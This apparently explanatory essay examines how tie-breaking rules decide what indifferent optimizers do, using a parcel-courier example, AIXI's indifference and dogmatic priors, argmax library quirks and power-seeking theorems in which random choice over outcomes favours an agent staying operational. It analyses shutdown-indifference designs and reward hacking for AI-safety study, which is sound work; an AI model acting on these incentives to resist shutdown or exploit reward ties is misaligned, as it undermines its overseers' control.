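# How tie-breaking rules decide what indifferent optimizers do

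## What is a tie, and what decides when the goal does not?

Decision theory models a rational agent, such as a person, a firm or a program, as an optimizer that ranks its options and takes the highest-ranked one. The ranking comes from a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Artificial intelligence researchers use the same model to build agents and to reason about how very capable ones would behave.

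Sometimes two or more options tie for the top rank. The utility function ranks none of them above the others, so something else determines what the agent does, such as the order of a list, a random draw, a default action, or even a rounding error. These ties matter because designers sometimes create them on purpose. Several proposals for keeping AI systems under human control make an agent indifferent to some event, such as its own shutdown, or limit how hard it optimizes, so that many options become equally acceptable. In these designs, much of the agent's behaviour can depend on whatever breaks the tie.

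### From a utility function to a set of options

An agent seldom knows what the outcome of its actions will be, so it compares options by expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome under the option, then adds up the results. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), where a is an option and the sum runs over the outcomes o.

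The usual justification for this procedure is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo sets out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If its preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then the agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function. An agent can be indifferent any number of times without breaking an axiom.

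In a small example, an agent must deliver a parcel by noon. Delivery on time has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0, so a plan's expected utility is its chance of delivering on time. The agent has five plans available. The last column of the table gives each plan's base probability, meaning how often human couriers use it.

| Plan | Utility (chance of arriving on time) | Base probability |
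|---|---|---|
| Take the usual road | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take side streets | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Hire a backup courier | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Close the road to other traffic | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0.04 |

Hiring a backup and closing the road have exactly equal utility. Most people would see a large difference, since one plan costs a fee and the other strands every other driver, but the utility function includes neither the fee nor the drivers.

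A tie is a case in which two or more options have exactly the same, highest value. These options make up the optimal set, which mathematicians write as "argmax". For the courier agent, the optimal set contains the backup and the closure. The usual road and the side streets are also equal, at 0.90, but a maximizer will take neither, so their equality doesn't affect its choice.

"Choose the best option" therefore picks out a set of options, but an agent has to take one particular action. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) gives the standard formal treatment of expected utility, in which a policy is a probability distribution over actions and an optimal policy is any distribution that puts no weight on suboptimal actions. By that definition, an agent that hires the backup every day, one that closes the road every day, and one that tosses a coin to decide are all equally optimal.

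A tie-breaking rule completes the instruction. It is whatever selects one option from the optimal set, whether someone designed it or it got there by accident. If the courier agent chooses uniformly between the two tied plans, it closes the road half the time. If it chooses in proportion to base probability, which is 0.10 for hiring and 0.01 for closing the road, it closes the road with probability 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9.1% of the time. If it takes the first tied plan in alphabetical order, it closes the road on every delivery, because "close" comes before "hire". All three versions of the agent perfectly maximize the same utility function.

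Technical papers that define an agent by argmax often have to supply such a rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on AI safety, defines an agent's policy as one that maximizes expected reward, and notes that there might be ties. To break them, it numbers every possible probability distribution over outcomes. Among the tied policies, the agent takes the one whose distribution has the smallest number; if several policies lead to that same distribution, it takes the lowest-numbered policy. This rule always yields an answer, and it uses a policy's consequences before any other feature of it. But the numbering is arbitrary: any numbering would do, and a different one could switch the courier agent's choice from the backup to the closure.

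The other common remedy is to choose at random. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) considers an agent that repeatedly draws a hypothesis about how valuable each action is and then acts as though the hypothesis were true. If more than one action is optimal under the hypothesis, the paper suggests that the agent may choose among them at random.

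Ties also multiply when an agent acts more than once. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that any optimal action in one situation can be combined with any optimal action in the next, and the resulting policy is still optimal. If the courier agent faces twenty separate situations with two tied plans in each, it has 2^20, or 1,048,576, optimal policies. These include one that never closes a road and one that closes a road at every opportunity. A table with forty entries is enough to describe all of these policies, but the utility function provides no basis for choosing among them.

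### The constant utility function

The extreme case is a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome. Every option then has the same expected utility, so every option is optimal and the tie-breaking rule alone determines what the agent does.

If we replace the courier's utility function with a constant one, all five plans tie, including staying put. A uniform draw closes the road one time in five. The alphabetical rule closes it every time, as before. A draw weighted by base probability takes the usual road 60% of the time and closes it 1% of the time, the same rates as human couriers. An observer would probably describe that last agent as a fairly sensible courier with a mild liking for the main road, even though its utility function has nothing to do with parcels.

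Ngo arrived at this case while examining an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent. Coherent here means free of the self-defeating patterns that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule out. Yudkowsky reasons that strong optimization should remove any pattern of choice that predictably wastes resources. One disputed example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, spending $150 to end up back at the start.

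To test the argument, Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives two definitions of coherence for observed behaviour over time. Under the stricter one, behaviour is coherent if the agent has always taken the action with the highest expected utility according to some utility function over momentary states of the world. Ngo noticed that this leaves open how a coherent agent should choose between equally good options. The natural answer is that it may choose any of them. In that case, any sequence of actions is consistent with an agent that rates all outcomes as equal. Even the circular traveller, who seems incoherent, meets the definition, because a fully indifferent agent doesn't count the $150 as a loss.

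Ngo did not think that real superintelligent systems would be indifferent to most effects of their actions, and suggested ruling out preferences that feature indifference too often, but conceded that any threshold for "too often" would make the definition partly subjective. In a later note, Ngo doubted that the essay's two definitions were useful but stood by its broad thrust. The point about indifference holds without those definitions, because every behaviour maximizes a constant utility function. The practical lesson is only that "this agent maximizes a utility function" excludes no behaviour until one knows how much the function leaves tied.

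### Picking and choosing

The standard philosophical illustration of a tie is Buridan's ass, a hungry animal midway between two equal bales of hay, with no reason to go to one rather than the other. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, traces an earlier version to the medieval theologian al-Ghazali, whose example was a man between two equally appetizing dates. Leibniz held that choice requires a reason, and Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, quotes him: "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".

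Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser accepted much of that and called the remaining activity "picking". "Picking and Choosing", their 1977 paper, uses "choosing" only for cases where differences in a person's preferences determine what the person takes, a definition the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, his short appreciation of the paper. When preferences are symmetrical, the person picks, as when taking a sweet from a bowl of identical sweets or a can from a supermarket shelf of identical soup cans. According to an abstract in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1978), the journal issue in which the paper appeared, formal theories usually introduce indifference to make the preference ordering complete and don't develop it further.

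Ullmann-Margalit warned that picking decisions are "small" only in the sense that the agent's reasons balance, and they need not be trivial. By definition, the outcome of a tie doesn't matter to the agent, but it can matter to other people. The courier agent's decision between the backup and the closure is a case of picking in the full sense, and it determines whether a road is blocked for everyone else.

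Champagne points out that indifference might describe an agent's state before it acts, but cannot explain why the agent took one can rather than another. The social theorist Jon Elster looked for the cause in perceptual salience, or in some other feature of the situation that has no bearing on value. Champagne objects that this makes picking a disguised form of choosing, and thinks it at least as plausible that people have a separate capacity to settle on one of two equally good options. The dispute may remain open for humans, but Elster's account seems right for programs, because an item's position in a list has no bearing on its value, and an engineer can inspect that position.

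Another response is to deny that real ties exist. The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that apparently equal cases always differ in some respect that is unknown or causally irrelevant, and a sufficiently careful shopper could presumably find a difference by weighing the soup cans. More measurement would break many of the courier's ties too. If a better traffic model put the closure at 0.9901 and the backup at 0.9900, the agent would have a reason to close the road. But the extra precision would only refine what the utility function already counts, which does not include the other drivers.

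When reasons don't settle a choice, people can pick, randomize, defer or judge, according to Stone (2014) in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, and each method may suit different circumstances. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can also create a new reason through commitment. Someone torn between a career in philosophy and one on the trapeze can commit to a love of sequins and so make it a reason to choose the trapeze. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, take this ability to be a hallmark of agency and argue that AI systems lack it, because existing systems break ties by mechanism. Whether that disqualifies them as agents depends on accepting Chang's account, which is contested. The observation about mechanism is useful even without that account, because the code of an explicitly programmed optimizer determines what happens after a tie, and somebody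 can find this out before the agent acts.

### Telling a tie from a preference

Suppose the courier agent uses the alphabetical rule and closes the road on a hundred deliveries in a row. An outsider who sees only this behaviour would conclude that the agent likes closing roads. This is an as-if preference, a regular pattern in tied choices that an observer would read as a preference.

The economist Eric Danan (2006) studied the same confusion in human decisions. *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* separates behavioural preference, which is what the agent would select, from cognitive preference, which is what the agent likes better. Economists often conflate the two by assuming that an indifferent agent will visibly randomize. Danan finds this hard to justify, since an agent that does not care which option it gets has no reason to go to the trouble of randomizing.

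Danan imagines a planner choosing between policies A and B for two people. The first person strictly prefers A. The second is indifferent but, when asked, happens to select B. Moving from B to A would benefit the first person and harm nobody. But the planner mistakes the second person's selection for a preference, sees a conflict of interests, and may leave B in place.

In 1954 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, suggested a remedy called sweetening, which means adding a small benefit to one option and seeing whether the choice changes. An indifferent agent should switch to the neglected option for any bonus, however small, while an agent with a strict preference will not switch if the bonus is small enough. In the courier's case, raising the backup's chance of success from 0.990 to 0.991 shrinks the optimal set to a single plan, and the road closures stop at once,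 after a hundred in a row. The apparent preference for closures was therefore worth less than a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of success.

Danan turned Savage's informal suggestion into a theorem and gave an example that shows why the theorem needs assumptions. In the example, an agent choosing between bundles of two goods always takes the one with the larger total and, when totals are equal, the one with more of the first good. So it takes three units of the first good and one of the second over one of the first and three of the second. At least three accounts of its tastes fit this behaviour. It may care about the total first and the first good second. It may care only about the total and use the first good to break ties. Or it may care about nothing, in which case the entire pattern is an as-if preference.

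Sweetening the rejected bundle separates the first two accounts. The agent switches to that bundle if we add any amount to it, however small. A choice that flips under an arbitrarily small change shows indifference, provided that the agent's tastes are continuous, meaning that they do not jump when the options barely change. To rule out the third account, Danan has to assume that the agent is never satiated, so that close to any bundle there is another it likes better. If both assumptions hold and the agent always takes an option it strictly prefers, only one account of its tastes fits its behaviour, namely that it cares about the total.

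These conditions limit what the test can establish about an artificial agent. The sweetener has to be something that raises the agent's utility. Savage could use money because people generally want more of it, but a cash bonus would make no difference to the courier agent, since its utility depends only on the chance of arriving by noon. Danan also assumes that the agent can compare any two options. This excludes preferential gaps, where an agent has no preference between two options and still has none after either is slightly sweetened. The test also fails for the constant utility function, because no sweetener exists for an agent that values nothing. However much the backup plan improves, the alphabetical rule still closes the road, so an observer who relied on sweetening would wrongly conclude that the agent strictly prefers the closure.

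## When does a goal leave many options exactly tied?

A better traffic model would probably break the tie between the courier agent's two best plans, since real estimates are seldom exactly equal. This could suggest that exact ties are too rare to matter.

Theorems support this objection. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a paper on the incentives of AI agents, represents each way of behaving as a list of numbers that record how much the agent visits each state of the world. A reward function gives each state a value, and a way of behaving earns the sum of those values weighted by the visits. Two different ways of behaving earn the same total only if the rewards satisfy a particular equation. With two states, the reward functions that satisfy it form a line in a plane. A line has no area, so a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability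 of falling on it. Any finite set of behaviours produces finitely many such lines, so the probability of a tie for first place is also zero.

One can also fix the rewards and randomize the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) randomly draw the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. They prove that for any reward that differs between at least two states, almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy among those that always take the same action in the same state. To do so, they treat the performance gap between two policies as a function of the environment. This function is so smooth that it must equal zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing an environment in which one policy does better than the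 other.

These results are correct, but they describe problems drawn at random from a continuous range, and people don't choose goals that way. Someone who wants a parcel delivered asks for it "by noon", a goal that is either met or not. Harwood and colleagues also have to exclude the case where the agent acts only once and some starting states have probability zero, because two policies that differ only in those states score the same in every environment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves uniqueness for patterns of visits to states, so actions can still tie. Two actions with identical effects on the state, for example, tie under every reward function.

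### Ties that better measurement would not break

One source of ties is a goal that saturates, meaning its value cannot go any higher. Suppose the courier agent delivers the parcel at eleven. Its utility is now 1, and nothing it does in the next hour can change that. Driving home, parking across a junction and closing the road all tie, and a better traffic model would not break the tie. Plans also tie at the bottom of the scale. If noon passes without a delivery, every remaining plan is worth 0, including delivering the parcel at 12:05. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point about traps, which are parts of an environment that an agent cannot leave. Once the agent is in one, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal.

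Finite horizons produce ties in a similar way. If an agent gives no weight to anything after its last step, two options that differ only in their later consequences have equal value. So the courier agent has no reason either to reopen a road at noon or to leave it closed.

Options also tie when they differ only in features that the utility function leaves out. The 2026 paper *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* discusses an example from planning software. A standard search algorithm ranks partial plans by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. If some actions cost nothing, many partial plans receive the same score, forming what researchers call a plateau. The tie-breaking rule then affects how many partial plans the program examines before it finishes.

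Language models are a more recent example. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, points out that several words or phrases can be equally valid continuations of a text, so the condition that only one action is optimal often fails. A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to a short correct solution and a long one, and to a sound argument and a fabricated one that reaches the correct answer.

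A tiny random change to the rewards would usually remove any of these ties, as a defender of the rarity objection could point out, but that change would then determine what the agent does, so it would itself be the tie-breaking rule. Xu proves that a small change in reward changes the value of each action by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step, but can change the agent's behaviour abruptly. For example, if ten actions tie and the agent chooses uniformly among them, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them raises its probability from 10% to 100%.

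Designers sometimes tie options on purpose, for instance to make an agent indifferent to its own shutdown. A training signal can also tie a model's options by accident.

The remaining source of ties is the agent's beliefs. A gambler who has the same expectations of two unfamiliar slot machines is exactly indifferent about which to try first, however much the gambler wants money. The random environments of Harwood and colleagues have the same symmetry, because relabelling the actions doesn't change their distribution. An agent that knows only this distribution will therefore face a tie on its first move, although it would almost never face one if it knew which environment it was in.

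The gambler's tie usually ends after a few pulls, when one machine starts to look better. Computer scientists Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed a set of beliefs under which an agent's options stay tied for its whole life.

### AIXI and its reference machine

Their construction concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each one a weight, and updates the weights as it gets evidence. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of what a perfectly general learner would do, and they still extend it. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans,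 Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings.

AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with, favours simple environments. A program k bits long receives weight 2^(−k), so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so all lengths are measured on one chosen reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program.

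When the task is only to predict a sequence, the choice of machine makes little difference, because switching machines changes the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. Their first result is a case in which AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties between actions that share the highest value. In defining the agent, however, they call the method of breaking such ties "irrelevant", and they use the same word in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

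### The indifference prior

The theorem applies to an AIXI with a finite lifetime of m steps, meaning that it gives no weight to rewards after step m. For any such lifetime, there is a reference machine whose prior makes every policy optimal. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior.

To prove it, they start with an ordinary reference machine U and an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. They then define a new machine, U′, which reads the first m bits of any program as a key and the rest as an ordinary program for U. Before U′ passes the agent's actions to that program, it combines them with the key by an operation called XOR. Where the key has a 0, the action stays the same, and where the key has a 1, the action flips. If s is the key, p the ordinary program and a the sequence of actions, then

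U′(sp, a) = U(p, a XOR s).

Every ordinary program now occurs 2^m times on the new machine, once with each possible key, and all of these copies have equal weight. To predict what it will observe, the agent adds up the weights of all the combinations of key and program that would produce each observation. For any given sequence of actions, as the key runs through all the m-bit strings, the scrambled actions also run through all of them, each exactly once. A different sequence of actions would reorder the terms of the sum but leave the total the same.

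The agent therefore assigns the same probabilities to observations and rewards in its first m steps, whatever it does. It gives no weight to later steps, so all policies have equal value. For more than two actions, the proof replaces XOR with addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

The simplest case is a lifetime of one step. Suppose the ordinary program gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. The key is then a single bit, and the agent considers both values equally likely.

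| Key bit | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (action unchanged) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (action flipped) | 1 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even with a longer lifetime, the agent couldn't use experience to predict the next bit of the key. Suppose it takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1. If it knew that it was dealing with this program, it could infer that the first bit of the key was 0. But the second bit is independent of the first, so the agent would still know nothing about how the machine will respond to its next action. The one-time pad, a classic method of encryption, is secure for the same reason.

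This scrambling exists only in the agent's beliefs, so tie-breaking can determine all of the reward AIXI actually gets, even though it doesn't affect the reward AIXI expects. Suppose action 1 really does give a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent lives for 100 steps. It will get a total of 0 if it breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered action, 100 if it favours the higher-numbered action, and 50 on average if it tosses a coin each time. The agent calculates that all three rules are optimal, and nothing it observes in its lifetime will change that.

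This agent values reward as much as any other AIXI does, unlike an agent with a constant utility function. Its options tie because it believes it can't influence the reward. The result also affects Shane Legg and Hutter's well-known measure of machine intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, using the same kind of weights. If the weights come from the indifference prior, every policy gets the highest possible score.

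Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the construction has limits. They call the machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. For an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps, even the simplest environment would need a program of more than 1,000 bits. The machine also has to be built for a particular lifetime, because its key covers only the first m actions. If the agent lived longer, its later actions would reach the program unscrambled and the proof would fail.

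Leike and Hutter consider a rule for excluding such machines based on translation, meaning how many extra bits one machine needs to run programs written for another. The ordinary machine needs few extra bits to imitate the scrambling one, since the lifetime adds only the bits needed to specify the number m. Translation in the other direction can take m bits. Requiring short translations both ways would therefore exclude the scrambling machine for long lifetimes, but the rule would need a trusted machine to compare against, and choosing that machine is the original problem. Markus Müller (2010) tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the method has no solution.

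An engineer is unlikely to give an agent the indifference prior by accident, but the theorem shows that an agent can care about reward, reason perfectly from its beliefs, and still have all its behaviour decided by the tie-breaking rule. More commonly, an agent believes that one particular choice makes no difference, as the gambler does before the first pull.

### The dogmatic prior

A prior can also control behaviour without any tie. Leike and Hutter's second construction is the dogmatic prior. For any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish, they find a prior that makes that policy the agent's only optimal one, as long as the agent expects it to earn more than some small amount ε.

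To deter the agent from deviating from the policy, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". The new prior puts most of its weight on that environment and a little on the usual mixture of environments. If ε is 0.1, the weights are about 91% and 9%.

If the best possible future is worth 1, an agent that deviates from the policy can expect at most 0.09, because it gets nothing in the 91% case. An agent that obeys can expect whatever the policy normally earns, so obeying is strictly better whenever that is more than 0.1. As long as the agent obeys, the threatening environment produces exactly the same observations as the normal one, so the 91% it assigns to the threatening environment never changes.

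Leike and Hutter describe an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct answer. The agent keeps following its dogma, a policy that gets only every third bit right and earns an average of 1/3, although random guessing would earn an average of 1/2.

Two agents could therefore take action 0 at every step for different reasons. One has the indifference prior and a tie-breaking rule that favours lower numbers, while the other has a dogmatic prior. Sweetening would distinguish them if we could make each agent expect a small bonus for action 1. The indifferent agent would switch for any bonus. If the dogmatic agent expected its policy to earn 0.5, it would refuse any bonus below about 0.41. A new tie-breaking rule would completely change the indifferent agent's behaviour but have no effect on the dogmatic agent, which never faces a tie.

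With a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter can choose ε small enough that the policy's expected future reward always exceeds ε, so some set of beliefs makes any given policy the only optimal one for the agent's whole life. Rewards can have the same effect. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment of a standard kind, and for any policy that doesn't randomize, some reward function makes that policy the only optimal one. So without information about an agent's beliefs or rewards, we can't tell from its actions whether it was breaking ties.

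### Detecting a tie

An agent has to know that it faces a tie before it can apply a tie-breaking rule. Leike observes that choosing between tied actions is easy, but determining that they are tied is difficult. The courier agent only has to compare 0.99 with 0.99, but in general an option's value is the limit of an endless calculation, which a computer can only approximate more and more closely. If two values differ, good enough approximations will eventually show the difference, but if they are equal, the approximations may agree to a thousand decimal places and the computer still can't rule out a difference in the next one.

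Leike constructs an environment in which an agent could find a tie only by answering an extremely hard mathematical question. One version uses a computer program that may or may not halt, depending on its input. The agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The other action gives the same reward if the program halts on a hidden number i, but no reward if the program runs forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to i being 0, 1/4 to i being 1, 1/8 to i being 2, and so on.

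The two actions tie only if the program halts on every input. If the tie-breaking rule favours the risky action, a perfectly optimal agent will take it in exactly that case. Anyone who watched the agent would learn whether the program always halts. No computer can answer this question for every program, even with an oracle for the halting problem, which would reveal whether a program halts on a given input.

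The usual solution is to accept an option whose value is within some margin ε of the best. Leike's procedure estimates the value of each action to within ε/2 and takes the one with the highest estimate, using a fixed order of the actions to break ties between estimates. The agent never has to establish that two true values are equal. In the example, if the program fails to halt only on input 20, the risky action is worth 1/2^21 less than the safe one, or about one part in two million. An agent with a margin of 0.001 can take either action without finding out whether their values differ.

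Accepting a near-optimal action makes the agent's task easier. If the agent knows its environment and a computer can calculate the environment's probabilities, an ordinary program can find a near-optimal action and stop. For an exactly optimal policy, Leike proves only that some program's answers will eventually settle on the right action, and the program may never indicate that they have settled. Both tasks are harder for AIXI. Some near-optimal versions have answers that settle in this way, but for some reference machines no ordinary program can compute even a near-optimal action and stop.

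A margin also weakens the objection that ties are rare, because near-ties are common even among random values. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, with values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The chance of an exact tie for the best is zero, but on average about ten other options will be within 0.01 of the best. An agent with a margin of 0.01 may take any of them, and errors in its estimates can determine which one it takes.

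The courier agent also has more options when the margin is larger. With a margin of 0.01, it will still either hire the backup or close the road. With a margin of 0.1, it can also take the usual road or the side streets, which fall short of the best plans by only 0.09. The goal then rules out only staying put.

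## What do common tie-breaking rules favour, and does that amount to having values?

When several plans tie for best under the courier agent's goal, a tie-breaking rule picks one. Every such rule favours some plans over others, often because of something unrelated to parcels or drivers, such as a plan's position in a list or how many versions of it someone wrote down.

### List order and rounding

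The most common rule in software is probably to take the first of the tied options. Programmers seldom choose this rule deliberately, because it comes with the function they use to find a maximum. In NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, the function argmax returns the position of the largest number in a list, or the first such position if that number occurs more than once. In an example from NumPy's documentation, the list is 0, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5. Argmax returns 1, which is the position of the first 5 because positions count from zero.

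If the courier agent's programmer enters the five plans in the order of the original table, NumPy picks the backup courier. If somebody later sorts the plans alphabetically to make the list easier to read, the agent closes the road instead.

The rule can also change without anyone modifying the agent. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.argmax*, the equivalent function in a library for building neural networks, specifies the first position too. But in a forum thread titled *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6 found that the function returned the last position for a list of four zeros, and another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. If five equal values behaved as the four zeros did, a courier with a constant utility function would stay put every day under 1.6 and take the usual road every day under 1.7.

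When values tie, the current version of the function in Google's TensorFlow library returns the first tied position, but an older version doesn't guarantee which one it returns. In Huawei's MindSpore library, the result can depend on the hardware, because the function doesn't necessarily return the first position on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Rounding can break a tie before any tie-breaking rule applies. Computers usually store a number to about sixteen significant digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose traffic is light with probability 0.1, medium with probability 0.2 and heavy with probability 0.7, and two plans both deliver the parcel on time in all three cases. Both plans are certain to succeed, which the program works out by adding the three probabilities. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 comes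 to exactly 1, but 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.9999999999999999.

If the program adds in a different order for each plan, it will rank one plan strictly above the other. The difference is about one part in nine quadrillion, but a maximizer acts on any difference. It finds a single best plan, so it never uses its tie-breaking rule, however carefully designed. The same kind of error can affect agents that are meant to be indifferent to their own shutdown.

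A failed calculation can do more damage. Programs record an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, as "not a number", or NaN. AskPython's programming tutorial *Python np.argmax() function* reports that NumPy 2.5.3 selected NaN over 4. If the courier agent's estimate for closing the road came out as NaN, the agent would close the road instead of using a backup plan it rated at 99%.

### Random draws and the way options are counted

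Under a uniform random draw, the chance of each outcome depends on how somebody divided the possibilities into options, even though the draw seems fairer because it gives every tied option the same chance. Suppose the programmer replaces "close the road" with nine more specific plans, one for each junction where the agent could put up a barrier. All nine have a value of 0.99, so the optimal set now contains ten plans, and the chance of a closure rises from 1/2 to 9/10, although the agent's abilities and utility function haven't changed. If the programmer had instead listed a single closure and ninety-nine separate courier firms to hire from, the agent would close the road only 1% of the time.

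A draw weighted by base probability avoids this problem, provided that whoever splits a plan also splits its probability. The nine closures then share the original closure's probability of 0.01.

| Tie-breaking rule | Chance of closure, listed as one plan | Chance of closure, listed as nine plans |
|---|---|---|
| First in the original table | 0% | 0% |
| First in alphabetical order | 100% | 100% |
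| Uniform draw | 50% | 90% |
| Draw weighted by base probability | 9.1% | 9.1% |

A draw weighted by how often people choose each option favours whatever is customary. If human couriers double-parked on most deliveries, an agent that copied their frequencies would usually double-park too. Quantilizers, which draw from the best fraction of a base distribution, have the same bias.

Counting matters again if the agent always takes the most common of the tied plans instead of drawing among them. Suppose couriers who hire a backup spread their business evenly over twenty firms. Hiring any one firm has a probability of 0.10 / 20, or 0.005. Closing the road has a probability of 0.01, so it is the most common single plan and the agent closes the road every time.

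Image classifiers use a similar rule. Swanepoel and Corks describe systems in which several neural networks vote on what a photograph shows. If the vote is tied between "dog" and "cat", the program may choose whichever animal appeared more often in its training data. That is a sensible guess about any one photograph, but if dogs were more common, the program will choose "dog" in every such tie.

One could try to fix the uniform draw by grouping similar plans and choosing between the groups at random. With one group for closures and one for backups, the chance of a closure returns to 1/2. But somebody has to decide which plans are similar, and the utility function provides no basis for that decision, because it gives all ten plans the same value.

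### Default actions and cheap plans

Some early classifiers returned an error when there was a tie. Swanepoel and Corks trace this approach to a 1976 paper and note that other researchers soon criticized it. The equivalent for an agent is a default action, usually doing nothing.

A default rule favours inaction, but it only works when inaction is one of the optimal options. Before the parcel arrives, staying put is worth 0, so the courier agent needs another way to choose between the backup and the closure. After an early delivery, every plan is worth 1, and the agent stays where it is. This is usually harmless, but if the agent closed the road to make the delivery, doing nothing leaves it closed. For a van travelling at speed, doing nothing means not braking. A designer who wants a safe default therefore has to specify one for each kind of situation.

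Another approach is to add a secondary criterion, which the agent uses only to choose among tied options. Common examples are taking the cheapest plan or the one with the fewest steps. The result depends on what the criterion measures. A backup courier charges a fee, so if putting up a barrier costs the agent nothing, an agent minimizing its own expenses would close the road, whereas one minimizing delays to other drivers would hire the backup. The number of steps in a plan also depends on how finely the programmer describes the agent's actions, since "close the road" might be one step or a dozen.

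### Why a draw over outcomes favours staying operational

Choosing at random among outcomes generally favours whatever most of them have in common. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. An agent that picks one of these three outcomes at random doesn't value survival, but it survives two times out of three because Pac-Man is alive in two of the outcomes.

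Maximizers show the same imbalance if we consider many possible utility functions. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and each is a different utility function. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so a maximizer dies under two of the utility functions and survives under four. An agent that minimizes utility also dies under two and survives under four, because death gets the 0 in two of the six.

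Turner and Tadepalli trace these results to a property called retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting θ, such as a utility function, and assigns a probability to each set of outcomes. Let A contain only death, and B contain the cherry and the apple. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a fixed way of rearranging the entries of θ such that, whenever the procedure favours A under θ, it favours B under the rearranged setting. For a maximizer, swapping the values of death and the cherry is enough, because if death was the best outcome before the swap, the cherry is the best afterwards.

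The swap between death and the apple also works, and the two swaps never produce the same setting. When n rearrangements work in this way without overlapping, the procedure is retargetable n times over. The theorem concerns the orbit of a setting, meaning all the settings that one can reach by rearranging it. In every orbit,

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A).

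The proof counts settings. Each setting that favours A leads to n settings that favour B, and no two of these are the same, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, n is 2, and four settings favour B while two favour A.

The theorem also covers agents that maximize utility and choose uniformly at random among the best options when they tie. Suppose two of Pac-Man's three outcomes (the cherry, the apple and death) are worth 10 and the other is worth 0, which allows three arrangements. If the cherry and the apple tie for best, he certainly survives. If death ties with either fruit, he is equally likely to survive or die. Survival is therefore never less likely than death, and it is more likely in one of the three arrangements.

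Turner and Tadepalli contrast these procedures with a "stubborn" one that picks the same option whatever the setting. It isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply. A fixed list order is stubborn in this sense, but only when options tie. If death comes first in the list, Pac-Man dies in both of the arrangements where death ties with a fruit, and survives in only one. A fixed order can therefore reverse the imbalance that a uniform draw produces. With a constant utility function, Pac-Man survives two times in three under a uniform draw, but he always dies if death is at the top of the list.

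For an AI system, the larger set usually consists of outcomes in which it keeps running, since shutdown tends to be a single final state and a running system can reach many. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. An agent that leaves the first room can end up at many more possible screens after 1,000 steps than one that stays. An agent that picks a final screen at random and heads for it will therefore almost certainly leave the room.

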